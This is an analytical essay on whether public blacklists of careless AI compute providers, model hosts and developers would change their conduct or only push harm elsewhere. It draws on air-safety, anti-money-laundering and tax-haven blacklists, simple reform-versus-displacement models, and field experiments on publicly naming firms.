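# Public blacklists of irresponsible compute providers and model hosts

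## What a public blacklist is and whom an AI blacklist could name

A public blacklist is a published list of organisations or countries that an authority judges to fall below a stated standard. The authority publishes the names so that others will treat the listed parties differently, for example by closing their bank accounts or refusing their orders. Governments already use such lists in many fields. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The US Trade Representative's Notorious Markets List covers websites and marketplaces linked to piracy and counterfeiting. The US Commerce Department's Entity List covers organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence.

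The same tool could apply to artificial intelligence. A government, a group of governments or a private watchdog could name companies that rent out computing power without asking who the customer is, websites that distribute models built for abuse, or laboratories that release powerful systems without testing them. The named firms might then improve their practices or lose business. But their worst customers might switch to a firm that isn't on the list yet, which would move the danger without reducing it.

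### The parts of a list

The European Union's Air Safety List, which keeps unsafe airlines out of European airspace, is a useful example because its legal text sets out how every part of it works. *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005) makes the European Commission the lister, meaning the body that decides which airlines to add and remove. A committee of aviation experts from the member states advises the Commission. The committee votes by qualified majority, though every decision up to June 2023 had unanimous support, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* (2023).

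The criteria in an annex to the regulation require the Commission to consider whether verified evidence points to serious safety deficiencies, whether the airline is able and willing to fix them, and whether the national authority that supervises the airline is able and willing to make it do so. The Commission can use evidence from accident findings, bans by other countries, audits by the UN's aviation agency, and inspections of foreign aircraft on the ground at European airports. These inspections matter because inspectors can check an aircraft without relying on what the airline says.

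Before a decision, the airline has the right to submit documents, comment in writing and appear before the committee. In an emergency the Commission can impose the ban first, but it must then bring the case to the committee within ten working days. A listed airline may not fly into, out of or over the EU, and each member state enforces the ban on its own territory. To get the airline off the list, the airline or its national authority must show that the faults have been fixed, sometimes during a visit by inspectors. The Commission must check at least every three months whether the list needs updating.

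Some listers were slow to create a way off their lists. The UN Security Council set up a contact point for delisting requests in December 2006, and an Ombudsperson to gather information and deal with petitioners in December 2009 (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026). Without a way to earn removal, a list is unfair to those on it and takes away one of a firm's main reasons to improve.

### Naming and legal force, countries and firms

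Some blacklists only publish names, while others also trigger legal restrictions. The EU Air Safety List can do either, depending on the airline. The European Commission can list an airline that never flies to Europe, in which case the ban has no practical effect and the listing is only a warning to travellers. Such a warning may have little effect. The Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reports a survey in which half of Europeans knew of the list and 12% checked it before flying. Only 8% said they would book with a listed airline, but that is a stated intention, and travellers who never look at the list can act on it only if a ticket seller passes on the warning. A list without legal force therefore depends heavily on people who check such lists as part of their job.

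Lists with legal force also work partly through reputation. *The Law and Economics of Blacklisting* (Nizan Geslevich Packin and Hadar Jabotinsky, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) distinguishes the explicit penalty, such as losing the right to buy American components, from implicit ones. Credit rating agencies are likely to lower a listed company's score, which makes it harder for the company to borrow. Investors may also confuse the lists and assume that a firm the Commerce Department listed over trade has a money-laundering problem.

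Some evidence suggests that countries comply faster when a blacklist carries an explicit penalty. IFC Review's *How Credible Are Tax Haven Blacklists?* recounts that Liechtenstein gave in quickly when the FATF listed it under threat of severe sanctions, but was slow and combative towards a tax blacklist from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that carried no sanctions. However, the FATF's accusation of money laundering also carried more stigma than the OECD's accusation of harmful tax practices, which may explain some of the difference.

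Lists also differ in whether they name firms or countries. The World Bank and four regional development banks publish the firms and individuals that they exclude from contracts. U4's *Publicly available debarment lists suitable for ODA-funded contracting* explains that the banks have agreed on the criteria among themselves. The air list mostly bans airlines by country. Of the 128 airlines under a ban in June 2023, 101 were banned because the aviation authorities of 15 states could not supervise them properly. Another 22 were Russian, and only five were individual airlines from elsewhere. Naming a whole country includes companies that have done nothing wrong, but the lister does not have to inspect each one, and newly founded companies are covered too.

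Both kinds are conceivable for AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers a body that would monitor whether states adopt and enforce safety standards, and raises the possibility that future rules will limit access to powerful AI in countries with inadequate standards. The US Commerce Department has since made a threat of this type over chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, warns that the department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The department may consider penalties including import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system for the country, and Entity List designations for the people and firms involved.

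### Compute providers, model hosts and developers

A compute provider rents out the specialised chips on which AI models are trained and run. A large data centre holds tens of thousands of these chips and costs so much to build that many AI companies rent instead. The biggest providers are general cloud businesses such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. There are also many specialist providers, often called neoclouds. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating exercise by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 providers and rated 84, so someone compiling a blacklist could plausibly assess every provider.

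A compute provider controls access to its machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers can secure the models on their machines, keep records of use, verify who their customers are and cut off those who break the rules. The companies a provider needs to do business with include chip sellers, network carriers, lenders and the AI companies that rent from it. Of these, chip sellers have the most leverage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so sellers can withhold them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control.

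A careless provider may skip know-your-customer checks, which verify who a client is and what the client wants. Banks have long had a duty to make these checks, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed extending it to compute providers. Without the checks, a company under an export ban or a group preparing cyberattacks can rent large amounts of computing power through a shell company. A careless provider may also secure its machines poorly, so that an intruder can copy a customer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and then run or alter the model. Poor security is common enough to worry about. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, tested 25 providers between April and July 2026 and at some of them could see information about other customers, including banks and, in one case, a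 national intelligence agency.

A model host is a website that stores model weights for others to download. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) studied three: Hugging Face, the software site GitHub, and Civitai, which specialises in image generators. The host decides which models stay up, how easily visitors can find and run them, and who may download them. It depends on the people who upload models, on investors and payment companies, and usually on a cloud provider for storage. A host typically fails by leaving up a model built for abuse, such as one that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

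In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board, let it post there over 30,000 times, and put it on Hugging Face as "GPT-4chan". Hugging Face had no content policy covering the case. Its chief executive stepped in after three days and at first offered to keep the model up with more warnings and without the one-click features. Staff later blocked access altogether, but people had already had days to download the model, and a host cannot delete downloaded copies.

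The developer is the organisation that trains the model. It chooses which tests to run, which safeguards to add, and whether to sell access or publish the weights. Its counterparties are compute providers, investors, business customers and, often, governments. If a developer releases a model without testing whether it will help a novice break into computer networks, users will find out after release, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights if they are public.

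These categories overlap. Some developers run their own data centres, so no outside compute provider can put pressure on them. Microsoft rents out computing power, has owned GitHub since 2018 and trains its own models. A list that named only "Microsoft" would not tell a customer which of these businesses to avoid, so a useful entry has to name the activity as well as the company.

### What "irresponsible" would have to mean

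"Irresponsible" is a moral word, and a lister cannot apply it consistently without defining it. A listed company does not know what to change, outsiders cannot tell a sound listing from a grudge, and a rival or a minister can pressure whoever decides. Packin and Jabotinsky think blacklists are most dangerous when they punish ethical lapses that broke no law. They ask whether Burger King's parent company should have been blacklisted for keeping its Russian restaurants open during the war in Ukraine. For such cases, they want clear criteria that a company can challenge before it is listed.

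Yes-or-no conditions are one way to set criteria that anyone can check. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses them to grade countries' rules on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A country reaches Tier B if it has any policy specific to agents. For Tier A, it also needs requirements on permissions or human oversight, plus some regulatory action. The Tier B condition shows a drawback of this approach, since a country can meet it with a policy it never puts into practice.

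A blacklist could plausibly name compute providers that rent out more than a set amount of computing power without first verifying the customer's identity and ultimate owner. The lister could test for this by trying to rent through a shell company and, if it has legal powers, by inspecting records. Heim and colleagues note that providers already hold billing data and basic data on hardware use, which would show how much each customer consumed. A numerical threshold is also workable. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that supplies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in Macau, China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

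A customer can also test a provider's security. Nanos and colleagues gave every provider the details of its faults and 90 days to repair them. When a provider stalled or turned hostile, they told its customers and investors. Every provider eventually confirmed a repair in writing or passed a retest. This is encouraging, but these providers had supplied the machines for the tests. The firms a blacklist is meant for would not volunteer, so a lister would have to rent from them unannounced.

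A model host might be listed if it fails to take down, within 72 hours of a documented notice, a model whose own description advertises an abusive use. The lister sends the notice, waits, and tries the download link. Gorwa and Veale stress that models have good and bad uses and that people can adapt a general-purpose model for harm, so a rule about what a model *could* do would cover nearly everything. Basing the rule on the description avoids this problem but misses abusive models with innocent descriptions.

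It is harder to set a checkable criterion for developers. A lister could require that anyone releasing a model above a certain size publish the results of specified tests for dangerous capabilities on or before the release date, and that an outside tester confirm having run them. The lister could easily check the dates and ask the tester, but checking the tests themselves would be harder. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists safety testing among the things a verification system might one day confirm without exposing company secrets, but Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that a compute provider would need direct access to a customer's code and data to tell whether the customer had run a particular evaluation. The criterion would therefore catch a developer that published nothing, but not one that tested carelessly and found a lenient outside tester.

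### After the listing

Listing an organisation can have four outcomes. The organisation may *reform*, meaning it stops the conduct that got it listed. It may close. The harmful activity may move to an unlisted provider or country, which is *displacement*. Or the organisation may defy the lister by continuing the conduct and accepting the consequences, as the Pacific state of Nauru did with both the money-laundering and the tax blacklists until sanctions took effect.

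Real cases mix these outcomes. In June 2026 the Commission took all Kyrgyz airlines off the air list after twenty years, citing the country's progress in safety oversight. As part of that reform, the Kyrgyz authority had stopped five airlines from flying by suspending their operating certificates, which left seven, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). Customers usually cause displacement by moving elsewhere, and this can follow even a sincere reform. Once a cloud company starts asking for identity papers, clients who don't want to show them will look for one that doesn't ask. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work will likewise migrate to countries with laxer oversight unless many governments act together.

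A listed operator can also defy the list by *rebranding*, which means carrying on under a new name or company that the lister has not yet identified. From outside, this looks just like closure. The European Commission guards against it by identifying airlines, where it can, by their certificate or licence numbers as well as their names (*EU Air Safety List* page). A website or a small cloud company needs no such certificate and can get a new name for the price of a domain and a company registration, so a lister would have to track the owners and the hardware.

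Anyone judging a blacklist has to establish separately whether it hurt those it named, whether they changed their conduct, and whether total harm fell. For example, a listed airline may still sell tickets to Europe if it hires an unlisted airline's aircraft and crew to fly the passengers. The listing may then hurt the airline little, and the airline need not have repaired any of its own aircraft, yet its passengers to Europe are safer. The reverse could easily happen in AI, where a list might bankrupt a cloud company without reducing harm because all of its dangerous customers move to other providers.

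The number of names on a blacklist does not settle these questions. The EU air safety list held 128 banned airlines in June 2023 and 154 after the June 2026 update, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. The rise could mean that airlines got worse or that the Commission became stricter. The Commission maintains that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their carriers off the list. That may well be true, but the Commission is judging its own work. Aviation is also a favourable case for a blacklist, because an aircraft has to enter European airspace to carry anyone there. Model weights and rented computing power can reach users over the internet from almost anywhere, so a measure of total harm from AI has to include harm from unlisted providers.

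## Theory: when a list changes conduct and when it moves the harm elsewhere

A blacklisted company can pay to reform or accept the loss of business. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of which it will choose and whether its choice makes anyone safer.

### The provider's choice

Let C be what reform costs a provider each year, for example in staff who check customers' identities. Let G be the yearly income that it earns from careless service and would have to give up. S is its yearly revenue, and *a* is the share of that revenue that depends on counterparties who honour the list. A provider that carries on as before loses a × S, so it reforms if

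C + G < a × S.

A hypothetical cloud company has revenue of $1,000m, 60% of which depends on counterparties who honour the list. Reform would cost it $20m plus $30m in lost careless business, while defiance would cost it $600m, so it reforms. A hypothetical model host has revenue of $5m, of which only 5% is at risk. It carries on as before because reform would cost it $0.5m plus $4m in lost business, while defiance would cost it $0.25m.

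Neither case is close, since the cloud would reform if a little over 5% of its revenue were at risk, while the host would reform only if more than 90% were. Customers alone could not put that much of the host's revenue at risk, because $4m of its $5m comes from people who use it because it is careless. A payment company could, since all of the host's revenue might pass through it. A lister dealing with a small firm that has a bad clientele should therefore focus less on public opinion and more on the few suppliers the firm can't replace.

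Economists who study offshore banking have found a similar condition. Picard and Pieretti (2011), in *Bank secrecy, illicit money and offshore financial centers*, model offshore banks under pressure from abroad. A bank complies when the pressure creates enough reputational risk for its investors, and the efficient amount of pressure is either zero or just enough to secure compliance. Pressure between those two levels imposes costs without changing what the bank does. Donato Masciandaro, an economist at Bocconi University, points out in *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres, Capital Flows and Blacklisting* (2016) that real policymakers may apply too little pressure, in which case the listed country keeps attracting money.

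A provider may also pretend to reform. Masciandaro's earlier paper *Combating Black Money* calls this the "false friend" effect, in which a country passes the laws the lister wants but remains as hospitable to dirty money as before. Pretending costs less than C and lets the provider keep G, so it is the most profitable choice whenever the lister can't tell the difference. Criteria that an outsider can test make pretending harder.

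### From one provider's conduct to total harm

Even a sincere reform can displace customers, so total harm needs its own calculation. Suppose that after a listing a share *k* of the harmful activity stays where it was, a share *m* moves to another provider, and the rest stops. Suppose also that each unit of moved activity is *v* times as harmful as before. The proportional reduction in harm is then

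1 − k − m × v.

The result depends heavily on how much activity moves and where it goes:

| Stays (k) | Moves (m) | Relative harm after moving (v) | Result | Break-even v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | Harm falls 50% | 2.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | Harm falls 35% | 2.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Harm rises 10% | 1.33 |

The break-even value of v is (1 − k) / m, above which the listing does more harm than good. When 30% of the activity moves, that activity would have to become more than two and a half times as harmful to cancel the benefit. When 60% moves, a one-third increase in its harmfulness is enough.

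Moved activity is more harmful when the new provider is worse than the old one. A group preparing cyberattacks might leave a cloud that keeps billing records and answers police requests for one that does neither, so that investigators lose sight of it. The new provider may also have weaker security or let customers rent more computing power without questions. Moved activity can also be less harmful, which makes v less than 1. An abusive image model that moves from a popular website to an obscure forum will probably reach fewer people, and a customer who has to use slower chips can do less with them.

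These percentages refer only to the harm that ran through the listed provider. If a tenth of all harm ran through it, a 50% reduction lowers the total by 5%. Harm can also rise even if every listed provider reforms. If the invented cloud removes all its dangerous customers, k is zero, but if 80% of their activity moves elsewhere and becomes 1.3 times as harmful, the harm from those customers rises by 4%.

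Something like this happened in the campaign against tax havens. At a summit in April 2009, the G20, a group of large economies, threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) used confidential data on cross-border bank deposits from the end of 2003 to mid-2011 to study the effects. A treaty between a haven and, say, France reduced French residents' deposits in that haven by about 11%. Their deposits then rose in havens that had no treaty with France. Two years after the crackdown began, total deposits in havens were the same as before, and the least compliant havens had gained at the expense of the others.

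In the formula, k was roughly 0.89 and m roughly 0.11. With v at 1, the reduction is zero, and if the money was harder to trace where it went, harm increased. The figures are rough because the data include deposits of companies with no tax to evade and do not show who is behind a sham corporation. A recorded conversation illustrates how displacement works. One of France's richest people had $160m in two undeclared Swiss accounts when France and Switzerland agreed to exchange bank information. Her wealth manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had made such a commitment to France. The money went back to France only after the tapes became public.

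### Why each closure enriches the havens that remain

In practice, the other providers compete for customers, which the discussion so far has left out, and a listing changes that competition. In *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (working paper 2010, journal article 2012), Elsayyad and Konrad analyze what happens when a government tries to close two rival havens.

In this model, the government pays a haven to give up its secrecy. Some capital always stays in its home country, some goes only to one particular haven because of language or distance, and some goes to whichever haven charges less. The government sets its tax rate first, and the havens then choose their fees.

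In an invented example with $1,000m of capital, $400m never moves, $200m belongs to customers loyal to the larger haven, $100m belongs to customers loyal to the smaller one, and $300m goes to whichever haven charges less. The tax rate is 30%, so neither haven can charge more than that. The larger haven can always earn $60m by charging its loyal customers the full 30%. It will never charge less than 12%, because at 12% it would earn the same $60m even if it won all the mobile capital and held $500m. The smaller haven can therefore charge just under 12%, attract $400m and earn about $48m. In equilibrium both havens vary their fees unpredictably, but these are their expected profits.

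A joint offer that pays out only if both havens accept would cost the government $108m, which matches what they earn as competitors. Neither haven can become the last one open by refusing, because a refusal by either leaves both in business.

Closing the two havens one after the other is much more expensive. Once the larger haven has taken its $60m and closed, the smaller one has no rival. It can charge the full 30% on $400m and earn $120m, so the government has to pay it that much to close, for a total of $180m. Starting with the smaller haven costs even more, $48m plus $150m, or $198m. Elsayyad and Konrad conclude that a government forced to go one by one should start with the strongest haven. The OECD's campaign did not follow this order, since most of its recent agreements were with smaller havens.

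In this example, closing both havens would bring in an extra $180m of tax, so paying $180m uses up the entire gain. Investors are also worse off because they lose access to low fees. The model's government would therefore never complete a one-by-one campaign. It would also rather leave both havens open than close just one, since the remaining haven would collect higher fees from the government's own residents. The difference in cost between a joint offer and a one-by-one campaign is largest if no capital is tied to either haven. Competition then drives both havens' profits to zero, so a joint offer costs nothing, while closing them one by one costs as much as a monopoly haven could earn from all the mobile capital.

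The same effect could undermine an AI blacklist that named careless providers one at a time. A third invented provider, a mid-sized cloud, has revenue of $100m, of which 20% is at risk. Reform would cost it $5m plus $10m in lost careless business, and it would reform because that total of $15m is less than the $20m at risk. But if the lister first named two of its rivals, their customers might bring it another $8m a year in careless business. Reform would then cost $23m. Its revenue would rise to $108m, putting $21.6m at risk, which is less than the cost of reform, so the provider would stay careless.

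Applying the same criterion to every provider on the same day would avoid this, although the case for doing so is less clear-cut than in the model. If each haven expects the other to refuse the model's joint offer, neither has a reason to accept, though Elsayyad and Konrad show that a very small payment to a haven that agrees alone would solve the problem. The model also uses payments, whereas a blacklist uses penalties. A lister would have to threaten the last haven with a loss of more than $120m, when $48m might have been enough before, and some threats are costly to carry out.

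A bigger limitation is that the model has a fixed number of havens. Laffitte (2024), in *The Market for Tax Havens*, traced the legal history of 48 havens and found that demand creates new ones. He measured the demand facing each country by the tax rates of other countries, giving more weight to large, nearby ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in demand raised a very small country's probability of becoming a haven by 97%. Havens also updated their laws when competition increased, often by adopting the same legal devices as their neighbours. So even if a lister dealt with every existing haven at once, new ones could open. This is less of a worry with large compute providers, which need many expensive chips, than with model hosts, which need a website and some storage.

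Whether a haven gives in to outside pressure also depends on what its customers expect. In *Buckling under pressure*, Konrad and Stolper (2016) describe a model in which a haven resists only if enough investors have put their money there, and investors do so only if they expect it to resist. If investors are slightly unsure how well the haven can cope, it resists pressure below a definite threshold and gives in above it. A haven withstands the most pressure when its fees are neither very low nor very high, because very low fees earn it too little to make resisting worthwhile, while very high fees leave investors with too little reward for the risk that it gives in.

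Lenient treatment of customers can also make a tax haven more resilient. If investors can bring their money home cheaply, for example because tax evaders who come forward pay reduced fines, putting money in the haven is less risky. A lister who offered an amnesty to a careless cloud provider's customers might face the same trade-off, because the amnesty would make it easier to leave the provider but also safer to join it.

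### When a listing attracts customers

A blacklist might bring a provider new business. Masciandaro distinguishes three possible results of listing a country. Under the "stigma effect", money leaves. Under "stigma neutrality", the listing makes no difference because capital flows depend on other things. Under the "stigma paradox", money arrives because people learn from the list where to find lax rules.

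A careless provider has trouble advertising to criminals because it cannot easily promise in public to ignore the police, and criminals would have little reason to believe such a promise. *Combating Black Money* notes that a country has to build credibility as a lax jurisdiction before criminal organisations will use it. A hostile authority can supply that credibility by publicly declaring that the country refuses to cooperate. The listing may also entrench the country's bad reputation, because once respectable clients have left, it has less to gain from changing course and more reason to compete for the clients who remain.

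The same paper models a government that chooses how much dirty money to accept. Its ideal amount rises with the income it expects per dollar and falls with the damage to its reputation, the cost of crime at home, and the likelihood and severity of sanctions. Suppose a haven earns 10 cents per dollar and has an 80% chance of escaping sanctions, for an expected 8 cents. It loses 3 cents to a damaged reputation and 1 cent to crime, which leaves a margin of 4 cents. If a listing adds 2 cents to the reputational cost, the margin falls to 2 cents and the haven wants half as much dirty money. But if notoriety also lets the haven earn 14 cents per dollar, the margin rises to 5.2 cents and the haven wants 30% more than before the listing.

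For a provider of AI services, the reform condition should include the new business that a listing attracts. If a listing brings in extra careless income of A, the provider gains from being listed whenever A is greater than a × S. The invented model host had only $0.25m at risk, so $1m of new business would leave it $0.75m better off. The invented cloud would need more than $600m of new business to gain, which is hard to imagine.

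A listing therefore attracts customers only if the provider has little respectable business to lose and there are customers who want laxity but don't already know where to find it. If everyone in the trade knows which cloud providers don't vet their customers, the list adds no information. These customers must also believe that the lister has judged correctly, and the provider must still be able to serve them after the listing. The argument is most open to challenge on this last condition.

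Dirty money is of little use until its owner can spend it in the lawful economy, so even the most secretive haven needs a connection to respectable banks. If those banks treat every transfer from the haven as suspect, launderers can deposit money there but have no good way to get it out. Models of offshore banking support this argument. Bourgain and Pieretti (2007), in *Discipliner Les Centres Financiers*, find that an offshore bank is more likely to monitor its foreign deposits credibly when the international financial system is more integrated, and Picard and Pieretti also find that integration encourages compliance. A list is dangerous when it has no consequences, because it advertises the haven without cutting its connection to respectable banks.

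The reply works well for rented computing power, because a cloud needs chips, network connections and a way to take payment, and its customers lose access if any of these fails. It works less well for model weights, because someone who has already downloaded a model no longer needs the host or its business partners. A lister can still limit the host's income and audience, but publicly naming an obscure host of abusive models could easily send it visitors. It may be better to notify payment companies and storage providers privately first.

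The evidence that blacklisting attracts money to countries is suggestive at best. Masciandaro cites a 2006 study by Rose and Spiegel, covering more than 200 countries, in which being labelled a tax haven or money launderer could benefit a country's capital flows. But listers choose countries that already attract such money, so it is hard to know what the label added. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no general stigma effect from the FATF's blacklist in 126 countries. This is evidence that blacklisting does not reliably punish countries, and it fits neutrality at least as well as attraction.

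### The threat of listing

A blacklist can change conduct before the lister has named anyone. A provider compares the cost of reform with its expected loss, which is a × S multiplied by the probability that the lister will name it if it doesn't change. The invented cloud would spend $50m to protect $600m, so a one-in-twelve chance of being listed is enough to make reform worthwhile. The mid-sized cloud, before any rival's customers arrive, would have to spend $15m to protect $20m, so it would reform only if the probability were above 75%. The model host would not reform under any threat of listing, because it would be better off careless even if it were certain to be listed.

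The threat of listing can be more effective than the listing. A provider that reforms in time keeps all the business that was at risk, while one that reforms after being listed has to win it back. Suppose the mid-sized cloud could recover only half of its lost $20m after delisting. It would spend $15m on reforms to stay off the list, but not to recover $10m. The lister would therefore do better to give a clear warning and a deadline first. Once the cloud is listed, a delisting procedure that counterparties trust becomes more important, because it increases the amount the firm can expect to recover.

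The tax campaign shows how quickly a threat can work. Most havens had declined for years to sign treaties on exchanging bank information. In April 2009 the OECD drew up a list of 42 non-compliant havens while the G20 threatened sanctions. Within five days, every haven had committed to signing 12 treaties, according to Johannesen and Zucman.

The havens had not committed to much more than that. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did nothing to help the countries losing tax revenue, and signing slowed considerably after 2010. A treaty also required the foreign tax authority to name a particular taxpayer and show grounds for suspicion. The United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 tax treaties between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. The threat got havens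 to meet the criterion, but the criterion was too weak to stop the evasion. A haven with 12 treaties could still take money from countries outside those treaties, so Johannesen and Zucman take the resulting movement of deposits as support for the kind of simultaneous agreement that Elsayyad and Konrad favour.

Blacklists are also difficult to study because some providers reform before the list is published. Imagine 100 careless providers and a lister who announces that it will name offenders in a year. Seventy reform in time. The lister names the remaining thirty, which were the least likely to respond from the start, and three of them reform later. A researcher who looked only at listed firms would see that 10% reformed and might call the list a failure, although 73 of the 100 providers had changed.

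Comparing the months just before and after a listing will also miss part of its effect if banks start dropping the country's clients while the lister is still evaluating it. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, find signs of such anticipation around the FATF's grey list. The political scientist Julia Morse argues that this list works mainly through enforcement by banks.

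Crediting the threat with every improvement that followed would be just as wrong, because some of the seventy providers might have reformed anyway when a large customer demanded it or an insurer raised its prices. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the seventy with similar providers outside the lister's reach, starting on the day the lister announced its criteria. The researcher would also need to check whether customers turned away by the seventy had gone to the providers in the comparison group.

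## Experiments and natural experiments on naming firms, networks and districts

To measure the effect of naming an organisation, researchers need to compare it with similar organisations that were not named. They have found or created such comparison groups for infected websites, companies that send spam, American workplaces and Brazilian municipalities. None of these targets rents out AI chips or hosts models, but the studies give much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a before-and-after comparison of listed firms.

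### Private notices and public rankings

Criminals often spread malicious software by breaking into ordinary websites, whose owners may not notice. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, tested whether reporting an infected site gets it cleaned up faster. They used reports that the public submitted to StopBadware, an anti-malware organisation, over two months in autumn 2011. They sent detailed notices about some of the sites, brief notices about others and none about the rest. Within a day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those without a notice. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%.

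This effect came from private notice alone, and it depended on the evidence in the notice. A brief notice worked about as well as none, and a second notice from another sender added nothing. A lister who merely tells a cloud company that its security is poor should therefore expect little, whereas a description of the fault gives the company's engineers something to repair. But 38% of the sites with a detailed notice were still spreading malware after 16 days. Some of these sites may have belonged to the criminals, who also set up their own servers and have no reason to clean them.

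*How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of publicity as well as private reports. Most spam comes from computers that criminals have infected, so a company that sends a lot of it probably has weak security. The researchers sorted 7,919 American organisations into groups of three, matched by industry and size. One organisation in each group received no report. Another received a private report with its spam volume, some of the internet addresses responsible and its rank among its peers. The third received a similar report and was told that anyone could look up its figures on a public website.

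The researchers then tracked the spam for six months. Private reports had no effect, according to Brooks's *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, an account from the University of Texas, where the trial's senior author, Andrew Whinston, works. Publicity reduced spam only among the largest quarter of spammers, which cut their volume by a third. Whinston thinks smaller spammers saw too little spam in their figures to worry about. Service companies (including banks, hospitals and universities) and technology firms responded most.

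An effect on a quarter of the firms can still matter a great deal. If that quarter sent, say, 90% of the spam, the total would fall by 30% even if the other firms did nothing. A result that holds only for a subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than one that holds for everyone, but this one has an obvious explanation, since a company near the top of a public spam ranking has more to be embarrassed about.

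Private notices worked on infected websites but not on spammers. One likely reason is that malware on a website endangers the site's own visitors, while spam mostly annoys strangers. A website owner also has only one break-in to fix, while a large company may have infected machines all over its network. Neither trial tested these explanations, but they suggest that a lister can often settle a fault privately if it hurts the provider's own customers, and will need publicity or something stronger if it hurts other people.

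Neither trial measured displacement. Vasek and Moore checked whether the reported sites were clean, and He and colleagues counted the spam each organisation sent. A criminal who lost access to a hospital's computers could have sent the same messages through infected computers elsewhere, and neither trial's results would have shown it.

### When the source of the trouble is a paying customer

A later trial in Asia included companies whose customers might be causing the harm. In *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau to two equal groups. Each firm in one group received three emails between July and November 2017 with its security record and its rank among its peers, and a public website displayed the same information. The other group received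 nothing. Because the treated firms got both the emails and the publicity, the trial can't separate their effects.

By the main measure, treated firms sent roughly 13% less spam than the comparison group. Among firms that had sent spam before the trial, the reduction was about 35%, close to the American result for large spammers. A second spam database showed no clear effect across all firms and a smaller, less certain one among those earlier spammers. Spam fell after each of the first two emails, but after the third the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Zhuang and colleagues think the firms stopped paying attention. If so, a lister that publishes the same bad marks every year can't expect the same response each time.

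The researchers also counted phishing sites, fake websites that trick visitors into handing over passwords, and found no overall reduction. Internet providers and web hosting companies showed no improvement, while the other firms improved slightly. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a hosting company has little incentive to remove a phishing site because the site's owner looks like any other customer. The company also faces little legal liability and may object on principle to checking what its customers upload.

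An infected office computer brings in no income, so a firm gives up nothing by cleaning it (G is zero in the reform condition). A web host that removes a customer loses a fee, and a host that depends on abusive customers for its income would lose far more.

This is the trial's most relevant result for AI, but also one of its weakest statistically. Only 124 firms across the two groups hosted a phishing site at any point in the year, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. By one count, 46 treated firms had phishing sites, and six of them removed every one within two months of first opening an email or visiting the website. It is hard to credit the emails without knowing how many firms would have done so anyway. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies readily fix their own machines but are slower to turn away customers.

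### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

American workplace inspectors unintentionally tested publicity on a much larger scale. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to fines that large. The releases described the violations in detail and went to local newspapers and the trade press. A typical one concerned a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, which OSHA had fined $73,275 for faults such as missing guardrails. The town's newspaper ran the story the same day.

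Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, separated the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine by comparing plants just above and below the cutoff at which OSHA became more likely to publicise a fine. A plant fined $41,000 is otherwise much like one fined $39,000, whereas a simple comparison of large and small fines would mislead because firms with large fines are more dangerous. OSHA didn't disclose the cutoff, so managers couldn't aim to stay below it. The main outcome was the number of violations that inspectors found over the next three years at *other* workplaces in the same sector and within five kilometres.

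In Johnson's 2017 draft, workplaces near a plant just above the threshold had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than those near a plant just below it. The regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the probability of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each actual press release. The comparison workplaces averaged 2.36 violations, so the reduction was 73%.

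Two checks make this large figure easier to believe. When Johnson repeated the calculation with invented thresholds, the effect disappeared. Two OSHA regions had already used the $40,000 threshold for years before 2009, and in those years Johnson found the effect only in those regions.

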